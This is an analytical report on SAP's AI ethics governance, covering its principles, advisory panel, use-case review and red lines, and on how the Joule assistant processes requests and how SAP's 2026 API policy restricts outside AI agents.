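# SAP Business AI, the Joule assistant and SAP's AI ethics governance

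## SAP, business AI and the 2018 ethics principles

SAP is a German software company based in Walldorf, Baden-Württemberg. It sells enterprise software, which organisations use to run operations such as accounting, purchasing and personnel. Five former IBM engineers founded the company in 1972, and their first client, the German branch of Imperial Chemical Industries, used their programs for payroll and accounts. SAP is now the world's largest vendor of enterprise software, with revenue of €36.8 billion in 2025 and about 110,000 employees. In 2018 SAP said it had more than 400,000 customers and that its technology touched 77 percent of the world's transaction revenue, but it did not explain how it had reached the latter figure.

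SAP's core business is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which records an organisation's money, goods, orders and staff in one central system. This is useful because departments work from the same record. When a factory orders steel, a buyer enters the order, the warehouse books the delivery against it, and the accounts department checks the invoice against both before paying. SAP's current ERP product, S/4HANA, dates from 2015. SAP also sells more specialised programs, including SuccessFactors for personnel and Ariba for purchasing.

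SAP Business AI is SAP's name for the AI features, models and tools that it builds into these products. The buyer is always an organisation, but many of the people whose details are recorded had no say in the purchase. Employees do not choose the software that handles their pay and appraisals. A small supplier has to use its large customer's purchasing system. Job applicants usually do not know which program will process their application.

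An employer that receives 600 applications for one post might use a feature that ranks them. The feature has learned from earlier hiring decisions which kinds of application tend to succeed. It scores the new ones, a recruiter reads the top 30, and the other applicants see only a rejection. Guido Wagner, a chief development architect at SAP, used a hiring app of this sort to explain bias to business readers. He said that if nearly all the profiles in the training data belong to men, the system will disadvantage anyone who does not fit that profile. Sebastian Wieczorek, as SAP's head of AI ethics, made a related point in *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, an article on SAP's news site. He said that old data can carry the prejudices of past recruiters, and that automation can spread the resulting errors quickly and on a large scale.

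### AI at SAP before Joule

SAP founded its first AI unit in 2014, well before it launched its assistant Joule in 2023. Wieczorek, a member of the unit, says it considered the ethics of its work from the start. By 2018 the company was selling machine learning under the brand SAP Leonardo. Machine learning software derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

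SAP Cash Application, which SAP still uses as an example in its training courses, illustrates how business software uses machine learning. The program matches incoming payments to open invoices, and an accountant checks any match where the program's confidence falls below a threshold. The accountant can undo a wrong match, whereas a wrong ranking of applicants affects someone outside the company who is in no position to spot it.

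Wagner's article gives other examples of software harming people outside the firm that runs it. In one, an airline's pricing program raises fares in response to a spike in bookings, without accounting for the hurricane that customers are trying to escape. Wagner proposed a rule that would account for the event or alert a human. He was writing for security and risk managers, and he presented such failures as threats to a company's business model and reputation as well as to the people affected. This motive is relevant to the argument over the purpose of SAP's ethics work.

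### The seven principles

In the summer of 2018 SAP formed an AI Ethics Steering Committee of nine senior leaders, who drafted a set of guiding principles. Wagner lists the heads of design, machine learning, legal affairs, data protection and sustainability among them. SAP published the principles in September and announced that it was creating an outside advisory panel, calling itself "the first European technology company to do so". TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI*, a condensed version of the press release dated 19 September 2018, omits that claim, and five years later SAP had narrowed it to the first "major" European technology company.

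The full text, as SAP issued it, commits the company to the following:

1. "We are driven by our values." SAP will keep to its human rights statement, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and the law. The steering committee advises product teams on particular uses of AI. Where a use conflicts with the principles, SAP "will endeavor to prevent" it.
2. "We design for people." The software should add to people's abilities, and SAP designs it together with users, in teams of mixed disciplines and backgrounds.
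3. "We enable businesses beyond bias." Technical teams must understand the business problem and the quality of data that it demands. SAP also seeks more diverse teams and is looking into technical methods for reducing bias.
4. "We strive for transparency and integrity in all that we do." SAP will tell customers what goes into a system, what it can do, what it is for and where its limits lie. Customers stay in control of how they deploy it.
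5. "We uphold quality and safety standards." AI software goes through SAP's quality assurance and through tests under real-world scenarios.
6. "We place data protection and privacy at our core." SAP will communicate how, why, where and when its AI software uses customer data and anonymised user data, and will work with universities on better privacy methods.
7. "We engage with the wider societal challenges of AI." SAP will join debates about jobs, economic redistribution, AI as a companion or caretaker, and which uses in security and safety are permissible at all.

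Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. The fifth ties AI to an existing quality process, and the fourth contains a duty to inform that a customer could hold SAP to. Much of the rest promises only that SAP will strive, seek or endeavour to do something. None of the seven commitments prohibits a particular use of AI, and the seventh leaves that question open for public discussion. They also don't give the rejected applicant a right to an explanation or a place to complain. Transparency and control go to customers and users, who in the hiring example are the employer and the recruiter.

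SAP did not present the list as complete. In the first principle, SAP mentions "operational guidelines" still in development, and a binding company policy took effect in January 2022, more than three years later. SAP has since replaced the seven principles in the main statement of its position. *SAP's Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (SAP, 2026) keeps the old title but now contains ten principles adapted from a UNESCO recommendation.

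### The advisory panel and its record

SAP named five panel members at the start and promised to add more. Peter Dabrock held a chair of systematic theology, with a focus on ethics, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Susan Liautaud lectured on public policy and law at Stanford and ran her own consultancy. Helen Nissenbaum was a professor of information science at Cornell Tech. Nicholas Wright was a consultant affiliated with Georgetown in clinical bioethics and University College London in cognitive neuroscience. SAP introduced the fifth member, Henning Kagermann, as chairman of the board of trustees of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering.

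Kagermann had also worked at SAP from 1982 until he retired in 2009, serving as co-chief executive from 1998 and sole chief executive from 2003. The press release mentions none of this. There were good reasons to appoint him, since he is a physicist and had served on the German government's ethics commission on autonomous driving, but a former chief executive is an odd choice for a panel promoted as external. The omission also makes the release a poor guide to whether the other four members had past dealings with SAP. It does not give anyone's terms of appointment or pay.

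SAP's texts describe the panel's role differently. SAP's press release said that the panel "will ensure the adoption of the principles" and develop them further with the steering committee, which sounds like supervision. Wagner described a weaker role, in which an internal committee maintains and carries out the principles and the outside panel supports it. SAP wrote this weaker version into its rules. Under SAP's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022), the steering committee is to "obtain insights" from the panel. Cases the committee cannot settle may go to the Sustainability Council, a body of senior SAP managers, and those with wider consequences for the company may go to the Executive Board. The panel has no role in this process. It cannot stop a product, and the policy does not require anyone to consult it before a decision.

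SAP's later training material is inconsistent about the roles of the steering committee and the panel. In one course, the committee approves high-risk uses while the panel provides "independent feedback". In another, both bodies review high-risk cases. The first description matches the 2022 policy better.

The fullest public account of the panel at work is SAP's (2023) article on a two-day meeting in Walldorf. Dabrock, Liautaud and Wright were still taking part. The article also lists Paul Twomey, a founding figure of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. Another listed member is Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who had chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation. The article does not list Kagermann or Nissenbaum. SAP says the panel meets twice a year. It spent the first day of this meeting on products with generative AI, which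 produces text and other content. Members asked whether the software protected a person's identity, whether users knew what it could and could not do, and who would be liable when it gave wrong information. Their detailed findings went to the steering committee and the Executive Board.

These are the right questions, and the findings reached people with the power to act on them. But SAP ran the meeting itself. The office of the chief sustainability officer chaired it, and Thomas Saueressig, the Executive Board member for product engineering, sponsored the panel. His division builds the software under discussion. SAP published the panel's general conclusion, that its governance framework was "in a strong position" to handle generative AI, but the article does not include the detailed findings.

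Ruttkamp-Bloem gave the only specific example of the panel's influence. At the previous year's meeting, the panel had discussed how SAP might talk to staff about AI ethics and how teams would feel if ethical concerns held up their projects. SAP responded with an online course and an internal series of talks. She also credited SAP with a "bottom line" that it will pause a project over ethical concerns and rethink it. Her account is useful because she had advised other companies and found them worse, but she named no project, and the interview appeared on SAP's own site.

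Searches found no published opinions or minutes from the external panel, and no product decision that it changed. The searches did not cover SAP's annual reports, which may contain more. The panel's current membership is also unclear. As of August 2026, SAP's responsible AI page gives the names and job titles of all twelve members of the internal steering committee, but mentions the external panel without naming its members. The latest membership list found is the one from 2023.

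### Ethics washing and the case for outside advice

Critics of corporate AI ethics use the term "ethics washing", which *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes as the condition in which ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Principles and values pages then serve as communication, while product plans, release dates and partnerships drive decisions. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (2024) goes further and treats much of the AI ethics discussion as part of a campaign to soothe the public and deter regulators, calling it "harmful diversions at best".

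Under the narrower definition, SAP's panel looks open to criticism. The published rules give it no binding power, and its only documented effect is a course and some talks, which are more about communication than product decisions. The launch also had obvious publicity value. Liautaud, one of the new advisers, said in the press release that the panel "allows us to ensure an ethical AI", before SAP had reported any work by it.

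The wider charge, about regulators, is harder to support. SAP did link its principles to European policy, announcing in the same release that Markus Noga, its head of machine learning, had joined the European Commission's expert group on AI, which was to propose ethical guidelines. A company that helps write guidelines could soften them, but it may also have relevant expertise, and a seat on an expert group is not evidence of obstruction. The EU later passed a binding AI law anyway.

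There is still a serious case for outside advice. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, start from the view that such a board can reduce the risks from AI, though they acknowledge that several past attempts failed. They hold that much depends on the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, how it makes decisions, and whether those decisions are binding. On this view, a board without a veto can still be useful if it sees products early and reaches the people in charge. Wieczorek compared AI ethics work to translation between engineering and the fields of philosophy, sociology and law, and a panel that includes a theologian, a lawyer and a philosopher can help with that.

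A reputational motive does not settle the matter against SAP either. Ruttkamp-Bloem made a commercial argument to companies that those that govern AI badly will damage their reputations, end up in court and lose business. Fear of embarrassment can restrain a company effectively, but only when outsiders can find out what the company did. The secrecy of the panel's advice therefore seriously weakens SAP's case. If nobody outside knows what the panel recommended, SAP gets credit for having advisers whether or not it follows their advice.

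Judged by the design questions that Schuett and colleagues pose, the panel is a small advisory group that meets twice a year. Little is public about its agenda, and it has no published budget or voting rules. SAP has not presented any member as speaking for employees, applicants or suppliers. SAP would answer the charge of ethics washing better by publishing a single opinion from the panel, with its reply and an account of what changed in the product, than by issuing another statement of principles. Until it does, any binding constraint on SAP's AI has to come from inside the company, from the 2022 policy and the managers who apply it.

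## The Global AI Ethics Policy and the review of AI use cases

SAP turned its 2018 principles into company rules with the Global AI Ethics Policy, which took effect on 1 January 2022 (SAP, 2022). Under the policy, SAP reviews AI use cases, which are specific applications of AI such as ranking job applicants. Reviewing use cases instead of techniques makes sense because the same technique can be harmless in one product and damaging in another. A model that predicts which invoices customers will pay late may work much like one that predicts which applicants will do well, but a mistake in the applicant model can keep someone from getting a job.

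SAP has revised the policy twice. According to the company in Technology Magazine (2025), the first revision came in September 2024, when it based the text on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, whose ten principles all 193 UNESCO member states had adopted. Version 3.0 took effect on 15 June 2026 (SAP, 2026). It kept the ten principles, and SAP also consulted newer frameworks for it, including the EU AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

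### Whom and what the policy covers

Version 1.0 of the policy applied to employees who developed, deployed or sold AI that SAP had developed. If an SAP product contained a third-party component, such as the machine learning library TensorFlow, the policy applied to the whole product. It did not cover AI that SAP merely resold or bought for its own offices.

SAP revised the policy in 2024 to cover all employees, generative AI, and some systems from partners and other companies, because generative AI had made the earlier scope too narrow. "Virtually all employees are involved with AI, either as developers or users," Vikram Nagendra, a sustainability director at SAP, said in E3 Magazine's *SAP's New AI Ethics Policy* (2024). In November 2024, SAP introduced mandatory AI ethics training for its whole workforce.

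Version 3.0 explicitly covers all AI that SAP develops, whether or not it is for sale, and suppliers' AI that SAP embeds in its products, resells or uses internally. SAP concedes that it has less control over components it buys than over those it trains or develops. Endorsed partners and partners who extend SAP's products must follow the policy and submit to its ethics assessment, while SAP only recommends the policy to other relevant partners. Version 3.0 is looser than the 2022 version in one respect, because a subsidiary with its own AI ethics policy now has a "reasonable time" to align it with SAP's instead of having to do so immediately.

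### The ten principles

The current principles are as follows, with short explanations that mostly follow an SAP training course:

1. Proportionality: a system does no more than its purpose requires.
2. Safety and security: teams test and monitor systems and build in fallbacks.
3. Fairness and non-discrimination: teams test for bias, and users can challenge unfair results.
4. Sustainability: AI development follows SAP's climate goals.
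5. Right to privacy and data protection: teams use measures such as masking and anonymisation to protect personal data.
6. Human oversight and determination: people stay in control.
7. Transparency and explainability: SAP documents its systems, marks AI in the user interface and provides explanations of results.
8. Responsibility and accountability: people answer for what a system does.
9. Awareness and literacy: SAP offers learning material and events.
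10. Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration: SAP works with academics, regulators and partners.

SAP assigns the first seven principles to the teams that build AI and the last three to those who govern it. Proportionality, human oversight and transparency probably constrain design the most, since each can rule out a version of a feature that would work and sell well.

Under the proportionality principle in version 3.0, developers write down a system's purpose and tasks, and the finished product should match that description. A feature for scoring accountants' applications should not also predict who will soon take parental leave, even if the data would allow it. Teams must also analyse the setting in which the system will run and take steps against misuse. Until 2026 SAP called this principle "Proportionality and Do No Harm". The shorter title probably changes little,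 because teams must still minimise harm.

For human oversight, the most detailed rules come from the 2022 text. Before implementation, developers had to define how much the system could decide alone. A person had to set its goal. If a team connected two or more AI systems, it was supposed to test each of them and then the combination. Wherever a decision directly affected people, the team had to add human oversight in a form that suited the case. SAP defined three forms, which it still teaches:

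- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it once it runs.
- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's wider effects and decide when to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop has large consequences. With 600 applications for one post, a recruiter in the loop could correct any single score, while a recruiter on the loop would watch the overall results and might never notice that the system had ranked a good candidate 412th.

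SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, has described a stricter rule. He told FutureCIO that humans remain in the loop and must always make the final decision, and that the policy also requires human oversight of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. The 2022 rules don't go that far, since on-the-loop oversight allows a system to act without anyone approving each decision. Another SAP manager, Sudhakar Singh, came closer to the written policy when he said in CIO&Leader's *How SAP Is Building AI Agents That Think and Act* that an agent should have less autonomy the riskier its task is. A customer who relied on Herzig's version could expect more human involvement than the 2022 rules guaranteed.

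The 2022 policy gave outsiders much more transparency than the 2018 principles had. If a system profiled people or made automated decisions, SAP had to build it so that an affected person could ask for an explanation. The explanation had to say which group the system had placed the person in and why, and give the person grounds to challenge the decision. This would help the rejected applicant, whom the 2018 principles had overlooked. However, the duty applied only "to the extent possible". Developers who could not explain a model's output could meet the rule by warning users that they couldn't.

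SAP's course names two techniques for such explanations, SHAP and LIME. Both estimate how much each piece of input contributed to a particular result. They might show that a two-year gap in employment had lowered an applicant's score, but someone would still have to judge whether it should have. SAP's *Responsible AI* page adds that every user interface must display a notice when a person uses an AI feature or sees its result, with a fuller acknowledgement for complex or high-risk features. An applicant who receives only a rejection email would not see the notice shown to the recruiter.

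### The red lines

A red line is a purpose for which SAP forbids the use of AI. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023), a guide for development teams, calls the prohibitions in version 1.0 of the policy red lines and tells teams to stop work immediately on any use case that crosses one. Version 3.0 changes several of these prohibitions.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2022) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
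|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Targeting people by biometrics or other identifiable features in order to disregard or abuse their human rights | Targeting people by biometrics, including facial and emotion recognition, or by other identifiable features |
| Discrimination | Discriminating against people or excluding them from AI's benefits | Largely unchanged |
| Anonymised data | Identifying people in anonymised data | Reversing anonymisation |
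| Manipulation | Deceiving or unfairly manipulating people through public forums, media or similar uses | Any use with the goal of deceiving or unfairly manipulating people |
| Public debate | Undermining debate or democratic electoral systems | Undermining public debates or electoral systems or processes |
| Harm | Intentionally harmful effects | Systems designed to have harmful effects |
| Social scoring | No separate rule | Morally assessing or classifying people's social behaviour |
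| Environment | More than minimal explicit damage | No red line |

The surveillance rule has changed most. The 2022 wording banned surveillance only where its purpose was to disregard or abuse human rights. Hardly any customer would describe its own purpose that way, so a team could nearly always have argued that its product was allowed. The qualifier has since been removed and that argument no longer works, but teams still have to decide what counts as surveillance "to target" someone. Employers routinely record when staff log in and how much work they finish, and the rule includes no workplace example distinguishing such records from surveillance.

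The ban on social scoring raises a similar problem, since an annual appraisal also classifies people's conduct. SAP presumably included the word "morally" to exclude appraisals. This ban also seems to predate version 3.0, because a course that SAP based on the 2024 principles already includes it.

Version 3.0 of the policy has no red line for environmental damage and leaves the environment to the sustainability principle. Lombana Diaz and colleagues had grouped the red lines under personal freedom, society and the environment, and in 2024 SAP still counted intentional environmental damage as one. The old rule was hard to apply, because all large-scale computing uses power and SAP never said how much damage was minimal. But it gave employees a reason to demand that a project stop, and a general principle is easier to trade off against other goals.

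Most of the red lines concern a system's purpose. Bias that a hiring model learns from old data is unintended, so its developers could truthfully answer that the model's purpose is not to discriminate and pass the red-line check. SAP therefore depends on the later stages of the review to catch this bias.

### The review, step by step

Version 1.0 mentioned an impact assessment, but its procedure began when an employee had a doubt. The employee raised it in their own business unit and, if that did not settle it, emailed the AI Ethics Office, which then convened the AI Ethics Steering Committee. The obvious weakness was that a team that sees nothing wrong with its product will not report it. By December 2025, SAP required an ethics assessment for every use case (SAP, 2025).

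SAP has published the details of the process at different times, so some of the steps below may have changed since the date given:

1. The team completes an impact assessment at the start of development. Lombana Diaz and Welsch (2026), in *SAP AI Ethics Handbook*, the edition of May 2026, confirm that this applies to every use case.
2. The team checks the red lines. Under version 3.0, work on a use case that crosses one must stop.
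3. The team answers a set of risk questions. On SAP's list of 2024, a use case is high risk if it processes personal data, processes sensitive personal data, automates decisions, could harm people's well-being, or belongs to a sector such as personnel, healthcare or law enforcement. One yes is enough.
4. SAP's AI ethics staff check the classification (2024). If they find no high risk, the team assesses its own compliance with the policy and carries on (2023).
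5. The Steering Committee reviews high-risk cases and recommends further action (2024). The team may not continue development until it has done so (2023).
6. If the committee cannot decide, or a business unit will not accept its guidance, the case goes to the Sustainability Council, and the Executive Board may review cases that affect the whole company (2022).

The sources differ on how much power the committee has. The 2022 policy says it advises, SAP's 2024 summary says it recommends, and SAP's current course says it approves. The course adds that SAP may escalate or stop high-risk cases. The 2022 policy did contain one firm rule, that a system could not go ahead in its proposed form if nobody found an ethically acceptable trade-off.

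The risk questions are broad. Processing personal data is enough to make a use case high risk, and that is most of what personnel software does. For a time SAP also treated all generative AI as high risk, citing false outputs and unsettled copyright questions, among other reasons. The 2023 handbook sent those cases to the committee as well. Generative AI is no longer on the 2024 list, although a generative feature that processes personal data would still be high risk. SAP may have had to drop the automatic rule once generative AI had spread to most of its business.

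### An illustration: matching applicants in SuccessFactors

In this invented example, a SuccessFactors team is building a feature that compares applications with a job description and ranks them. Lombana Diaz and colleagues also use a SuccessFactors team as their example, but they do not specify what it is building. SAP divides its development process into five stages: ideation, validation, realization, productization and operations.

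During ideation, the team writes down the purpose: to help recruiters decide which applicants to read about first. It completes the impact assessment and finds that the use case crosses no red line. If the team had planned to score applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, it should have stopped and asked, because version 3.0 mentions emotion recognition.

In the risk questions that follow, the feature counts as high risk both because it processes personal data and because it belongs to the personnel sector. It may also handle sensitive data, since applications can reveal a disability or a religion. Whether it makes automated decisions is less clear. The 2023 handbook exempts recommender systems, and the team could argue that a ranking only recommends. Yet if the recruiter reads just the top 30 of 600 applications, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 570. The exemption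 makes no difference here, because the other answers already require the case to go to the committee. It could matter for a feature that used no personal data and fell in no listed sector.

The AI ethics staff confirm the classification, and the Steering Committee takes up the case. It might tell the team to remove graduation years, which reveal age, and to let recruiters open any application regardless of rank. If the SuccessFactors managers refused, the committee would prepare the case for the Sustainability Council under the 2022 rules. The Council's decision would normally be final, but a serious enough dispute could go to the Executive Board.

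In the validation stage, the team builds prototypes and tests them on representative data. Suppose 240 women and 360 men apply, and the top 30 contains 6 women and 24 men. The feature has then shown the recruiter 2.5 percent of the women and 6.7 percent of the men. The team has to find out whether the gap reflects differences between the applications or whether the model might have learned it from old hiring decisions. Version 1.0 calls for a test of this kind "where feasible" but does not set a limit on the gap, so the team and its reviewers must judge how large a gap is acceptable.

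Under the policy, developers should also involve affected users wherever possible. In the handbook's example, the team talks to potential customers and user groups, who for this feature would be employers and recruiters, but no one consults applicants.

During realization, the developers build the feature and add the explanations and data masking. During productization, they document the feature and its limits and set up a way for users to report problems. SAP monitors the feature once customers are using it. Version 3.0 requires monitoring throughout a system's life so that teams notice drift, a gradual change in how the system behaves. For instance, if employers began receiving many more applications from career changers, a model that had learned from conventional careers could start to rank good candidates too low.

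### The people who decide

The AI Ethics Office coordinates all this work. SAP says it established the office in 2024, though an office of the same name already had duties under the 2022 policy. It has two teams. According to SAP, one is part of the engineering organisation for Business AI and turns the principles into technical requirements, while the other handles governance and reports to the Chief Sustainability Officer. The engineering team is close enough to the products to notice problems early, but it is less independent than the governance team because it belongs to the organisation that builds them.

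Every member of the Steering Committee is an SAP manager. SAP's March 2026 list had eleven names, including Jan Bungert, the Chief Revenue Officer for SAP Business AI, and Walter Sun, the global head of AI. Bungert's job is to sell the products under review, and a delay to an important feature would presumably count against him. The data protection officer, the chief risk officer and the head of quality management also sit on the committee, and their jobs give them reasons to be cautious. The 2022 policy has no voting rule for settling disagreements and does not require members to step aside when a case concerns their own business.

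SAP has reasonable grounds for keeping the review inside the company. In its 2022 policy, SAP argued that AI was a new technology without settled standards, so judging its uses required expertise from across the business. The stronger argument is that an internal committee can examine a prototype and have the team change it before any customer has it. Regulators and journalists usually examine a feature after release, when it may already have sorted thousands of applications. Managers also have the authority to hold a product back, which the external advisory panel lacks.

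It is hard to tell whether the committee uses that authority, because SAP's *Responsible AI* page describes the process without giving the number of use cases reviewed, changed or stopped. The share of high-risk cases that the committee sent back for changes would be more informative than a count of stopped cases, especially if SAP also described what changed. A low count of stopped cases could mean that the review is weak or that teams drop doubtful ideas before submitting them. The share sent back would also show whether eleven senior managers can give proper attention to every product that handles personal data.

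The outside recognition that SAP cites does not fill this gap. Lombana Diaz and Welsch point out that, in one assessment of 2,972 companies, SAP was among the 12.4 percent that had a policy to ensure human oversight. That is about 370 companies, and the figure does not measure how well any of them apply their policies.

Stephanie Raabe, of SAP's Office of Human Rights and AI Ethics, said in the December 2025 article that it "takes time and effort" to consider risks to people as well as risks to SAP. Both concerns appear in version 3.0, which begins by stating that ethical AI builds trust, speeds up adoption and reduces legal risk.

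People outside SAP have one way into the process, the company's SpeakOut channel. According to the May 2026 handbook, anyone affected by an AI system can use it to report a concern anonymously. SAP describes the channel as independent, multilingual and open at all hours, but admits that it needs to be more accessible to workers in the company's value chain and is running a pilot to improve this. A rejected job applicant may not know to report a concern, because the employer may never have mentioned that SAP's software ranked the applications.

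## How Joule works and the dispute over outside agents

A user types a request to Joule in ordinary language, and the assistant answers it, opens the relevant screen or carries out a task. Joule's features go through SAP's ethics review before release. In daily use, what Joule can do depends on the user's access rights, technical filters and the functions that SAP or the customer has connected to it.

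### One request, step by step

Suppose a manager asks Joule which invoices are overdue and then tells it to send reminders. SAP's *Evaluating an End-User Workflow Example*, a lesson for software architects, covers the question about invoices but not the reminders. SAP's *Integrating and Extending Joule* explains how Joule performs actions. The two documents put some steps in a different order, but together they give roughly this sequence:

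1. Identity and access: SAP's identity services check who the manager is and what she may do. In S/4HANA, as SAP describes it, Joule passes her identity on to the ERP system, so she can see only the data and take only the actions that her existing rights allow.
2. Choice of function: Joule compares the request with a catalog of the functions in the company's SAP applications, taking into account her role and the conversation so far. It may hand the task to a specialised agent. If nothing matches, it searches SAP's help pages and summarises the results, according to SAP's *Feature Scope Description for Joule*.
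3. Grounding: Joule retrieves the relevant company records. A vector engine finds passages that are close in meaning to the request, and SAP Knowledge Graph, a map of how business data fits together, links each customer to its invoices.
4. Masking and filtering: software replaces names, email addresses and other personal details with pseudonyms and scans the text for harmful content.
5. Model call: SAP's Generative AI Hub sends the request and the retrieved records to a language model.
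6. Answer: the manager gets a summary of the overdue invoices, any trend in them, and a link to the S/4HANA screen that shows each invoice. SAP logs the steps.
7. Action: for the reminders, the model picks out a suitable function and Joule calls the ERP system to run it. SAP's own example of such an action is a request for time off.

The access check is the clearest safeguard because Joule gives the manager no rights she lacks elsewhere in the software. But it depends on her employer setting those rights correctly. If she can already open salary records she has no reason to see, Joule may make them easier to find.

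The masking and filtering step is less certain, because the order given above comes from SAP's *Exploring Use Cases for the Orchestration Service*, which describes a general service for building AI applications. SAP's descriptions of Joule do not establish that every request passes through all of that service's steps. The content filter is optional in that service. SAP's *Introduction to Orchestration* lists four categories that the filter detects (hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm), each scored for severity from 0 to 6. This kind of filter protects users from offensive text, but it would not flag a polite letter demanding money from a customer who has already paid.

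Neither of SAP's two walkthroughs includes a step where the manager approves the reminders. Joule might, for example, list 14 overdue invoices, two of them for customers who paid yesterday but whose payments the accounts department has not yet matched. Because the manager has the right to send reminders, the access check would not block them, and those two customers would receive demands for money they no longer owe. A preview of the letters would give her a chance to stop them. SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, has given an assurance that humans make the final decision. That would require a preview or something like it, but the 2022 ethics rules did not guarantee one, so a customer would have to check each function for itself.

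SAP's contracts prohibit the companies that supply its language models from training them on customer data, and SAP's *Does AI Train on My Data?* adds that these companies process the data only to fulfil the request. SAP itself, however, reserves the right to use customer data, "where permitted", to improve its own products.

### SAP's own models and those it buys

Joule gets most of its language ability from other companies. SAPinsider, a trade publication, reports that SAP chose Anthropic's Claude as the main reasoning model for Joule and its agents. Customers who build their own agents can choose from more than 70 models, according to SAP's (2026) announcements for TechEd, its developer conference, on 27 October.

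SAP develops models where it has data or expertise that general model makers lack. *How Joule Work and SAP Business AI Platform Are Powering...* (Bown, 2026) lists a model that writes code in ABAP, SAP's programming language, and others trained on SAP's data models and business processes. The best known is SAP-RPT, which makes predictions from tables instead of text. A model of this type can use a table of past invoices to predict whether a new one will be paid late (classification) or how many days late it will be (regression). The new version, SAP-RPT-2.0, is also meant to find outliers, such as an invoice ten times the usual amount, and to work across several tables at once. SAP and the computer maker HPE plan to run it on the International Space Station in 2027 to look for early signs of equipment failure.

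Customers can choose from 70 models, but Herzig conceded that tuning a use case to one of them inevitably brings some lock-in (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). He thought switching remained practical for customers who keep their use cases fairly generic.

### From chat assistant to Joule Work

SAP launched Joule in September 2023, at first in SuccessFactors and SAP Start, the entry page to its cloud applications. It later extended the assistant to other products and added agents. By January 2026, SAP had completed a two-way link with Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant (SAP, 2026).

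SAP changed course in 2026. At its annual customer conference that year, a reporter asked chief executive Christian Klein when he had realised that the company's AI message was missing its mark, according to Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* (2026). Klein said "the penny dropped" eight or nine months earlier, when SAP looked at users' feedback on Joule. Some of it was very positive, but he said it was still a problem that tools were spread across several products, including an agent builder on one platform and a separate data service.

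SAP's answer was Joule Work, a single place from which a user can direct work in several applications. According to SAP's *From intent to action with Joule Work and Knowledge Graph* (2026), it combines conversations, pages that AI assembles for the task, and access to Joule Studio, where customers build agents. In *SAP expands Joule into an agentic work layer*, Dotson (2026) gives the example of a question about a company's total spending. Joule could work out that the answer needs figures from both the ERP and travel expense systems, so the user would not have to open either. Manoj Swaminathan, SAP's product chief for these applications, told Dotson that customers should be able to observe and audit agents before delegating whole processes to them.

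The reported launch dates for Joule Studio conflict. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), written in May, described Joule Studio 2.0 as generally available, meaning any customer could use it. On 8 October, Bown, writing on SAP's site, still called Joule Studio "soon to be generally available". Herzig declared it available at the end of that month. The confusion may have arisen because SAP already had a simpler tool with the same name, described in its *Create Custom Skills and AI Agents with Joule Studio*. Late October is the better-supported date for the new version.

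| Product or function | Status | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Link between Joule and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Generally available | January 2026 |
| SAP AI Agent Hub, a register for managing agents from SAP and others | Generally available | 8 October 2026 |
| Joule Work | Generally available | 30 October 2026 |
| Joule Studio, new version | Generally available | 30 October 2026 |
| n8n workflows in Joule Studio | Early adopters only | 27 October 2026 |
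| Joule Sourcing Assistant | Pilot at Novartis | 6 October 2026 |
| SAP Enterprise AI Gateway, a central control point for AI traffic | Announced | 27 October 2026 |

n8n runs workflows with a fixed series of steps. Dotson (2026), in *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents*, explains that an agent can start such a workflow but cannot change its steps. In the reminder example, a company could therefore require the workflow to check for a recent payment before every reminder. This would reduce the risk of error, but the agent could still start the workflow for the wrong customer.

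### How far customers have adopted it

The available evidence points to slow adoption of SAP's AI among its customers. In a 2026 survey by DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, 77 percent of the members using AI ran it on non-SAP products, and 3 percent relied on SAP's. These figures cover SAP's AI in general, not just Joule. Searches did not find the number of respondents, the wording of the question, or a count of active Joule users from SAP.

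Forrester similarly took SAP's pricing as a sign that the company was losing the competition to supply AI agents to its own customers. SAP was charging nothing for Joule Studio or for running agents until the end of 2026. Free introductory offers are common in software, so this is weak evidence by itself. Forrester also noted that Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed 20 million paid seats, up from 15 million a quarter earlier. Many of the 224 agents and 51 assistants that SAP had announced in May were still in preview or open only to early adopters.

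The warehouse automation company KNAPP built an assistant in Joule Studio that helps workers solve technical problems, and SAP says the time to resolve them fell by about 90 percent. But KNAPP's consultant called the project a pilot. When Klein announced on 6 October that "the Autonomous Enterprise has arrived", SAP (2026) supported the claim with customers that included Novartis, whose head of procurement said in the same release that the company had recently begun a pilot. These cases show that the tools can work in chosen settings, but they are a poor guide to what the typical customer has done.

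### What the API policy restricts

If most customers run their AI on other companies' products, the terms on which those products can reach SAP data matter a great deal. An API is the defined route by which one program reads data from another or acts in it. On 27 April 2026 SAP published a policy on the use of its APIs. The text, version 4.2026a, is two pages long, and in it SAP (2026) sets these main rules:

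- Customers and outside programs may use only published APIs, and only for the purposes in SAP's documentation.
- AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" may use the APIs only through routes that SAP has endorsed.
- The same condition applies to scraping and to large-scale extraction or copying of data.
- Nobody may get around these controls, whether by custom code, proxies, impersonation or similar means.
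- SAP may monitor use and may slow, suspend or end access for those who break the rules.

A conventional program that sends each new order to a warehouse through a published API can carry on as before. An agent that reads a supplier's email, decides which records to look up and then places an order needs an endorsed route, even if it calls the same API. The policy does not limit any legal duty SAP has to let customers export their data.

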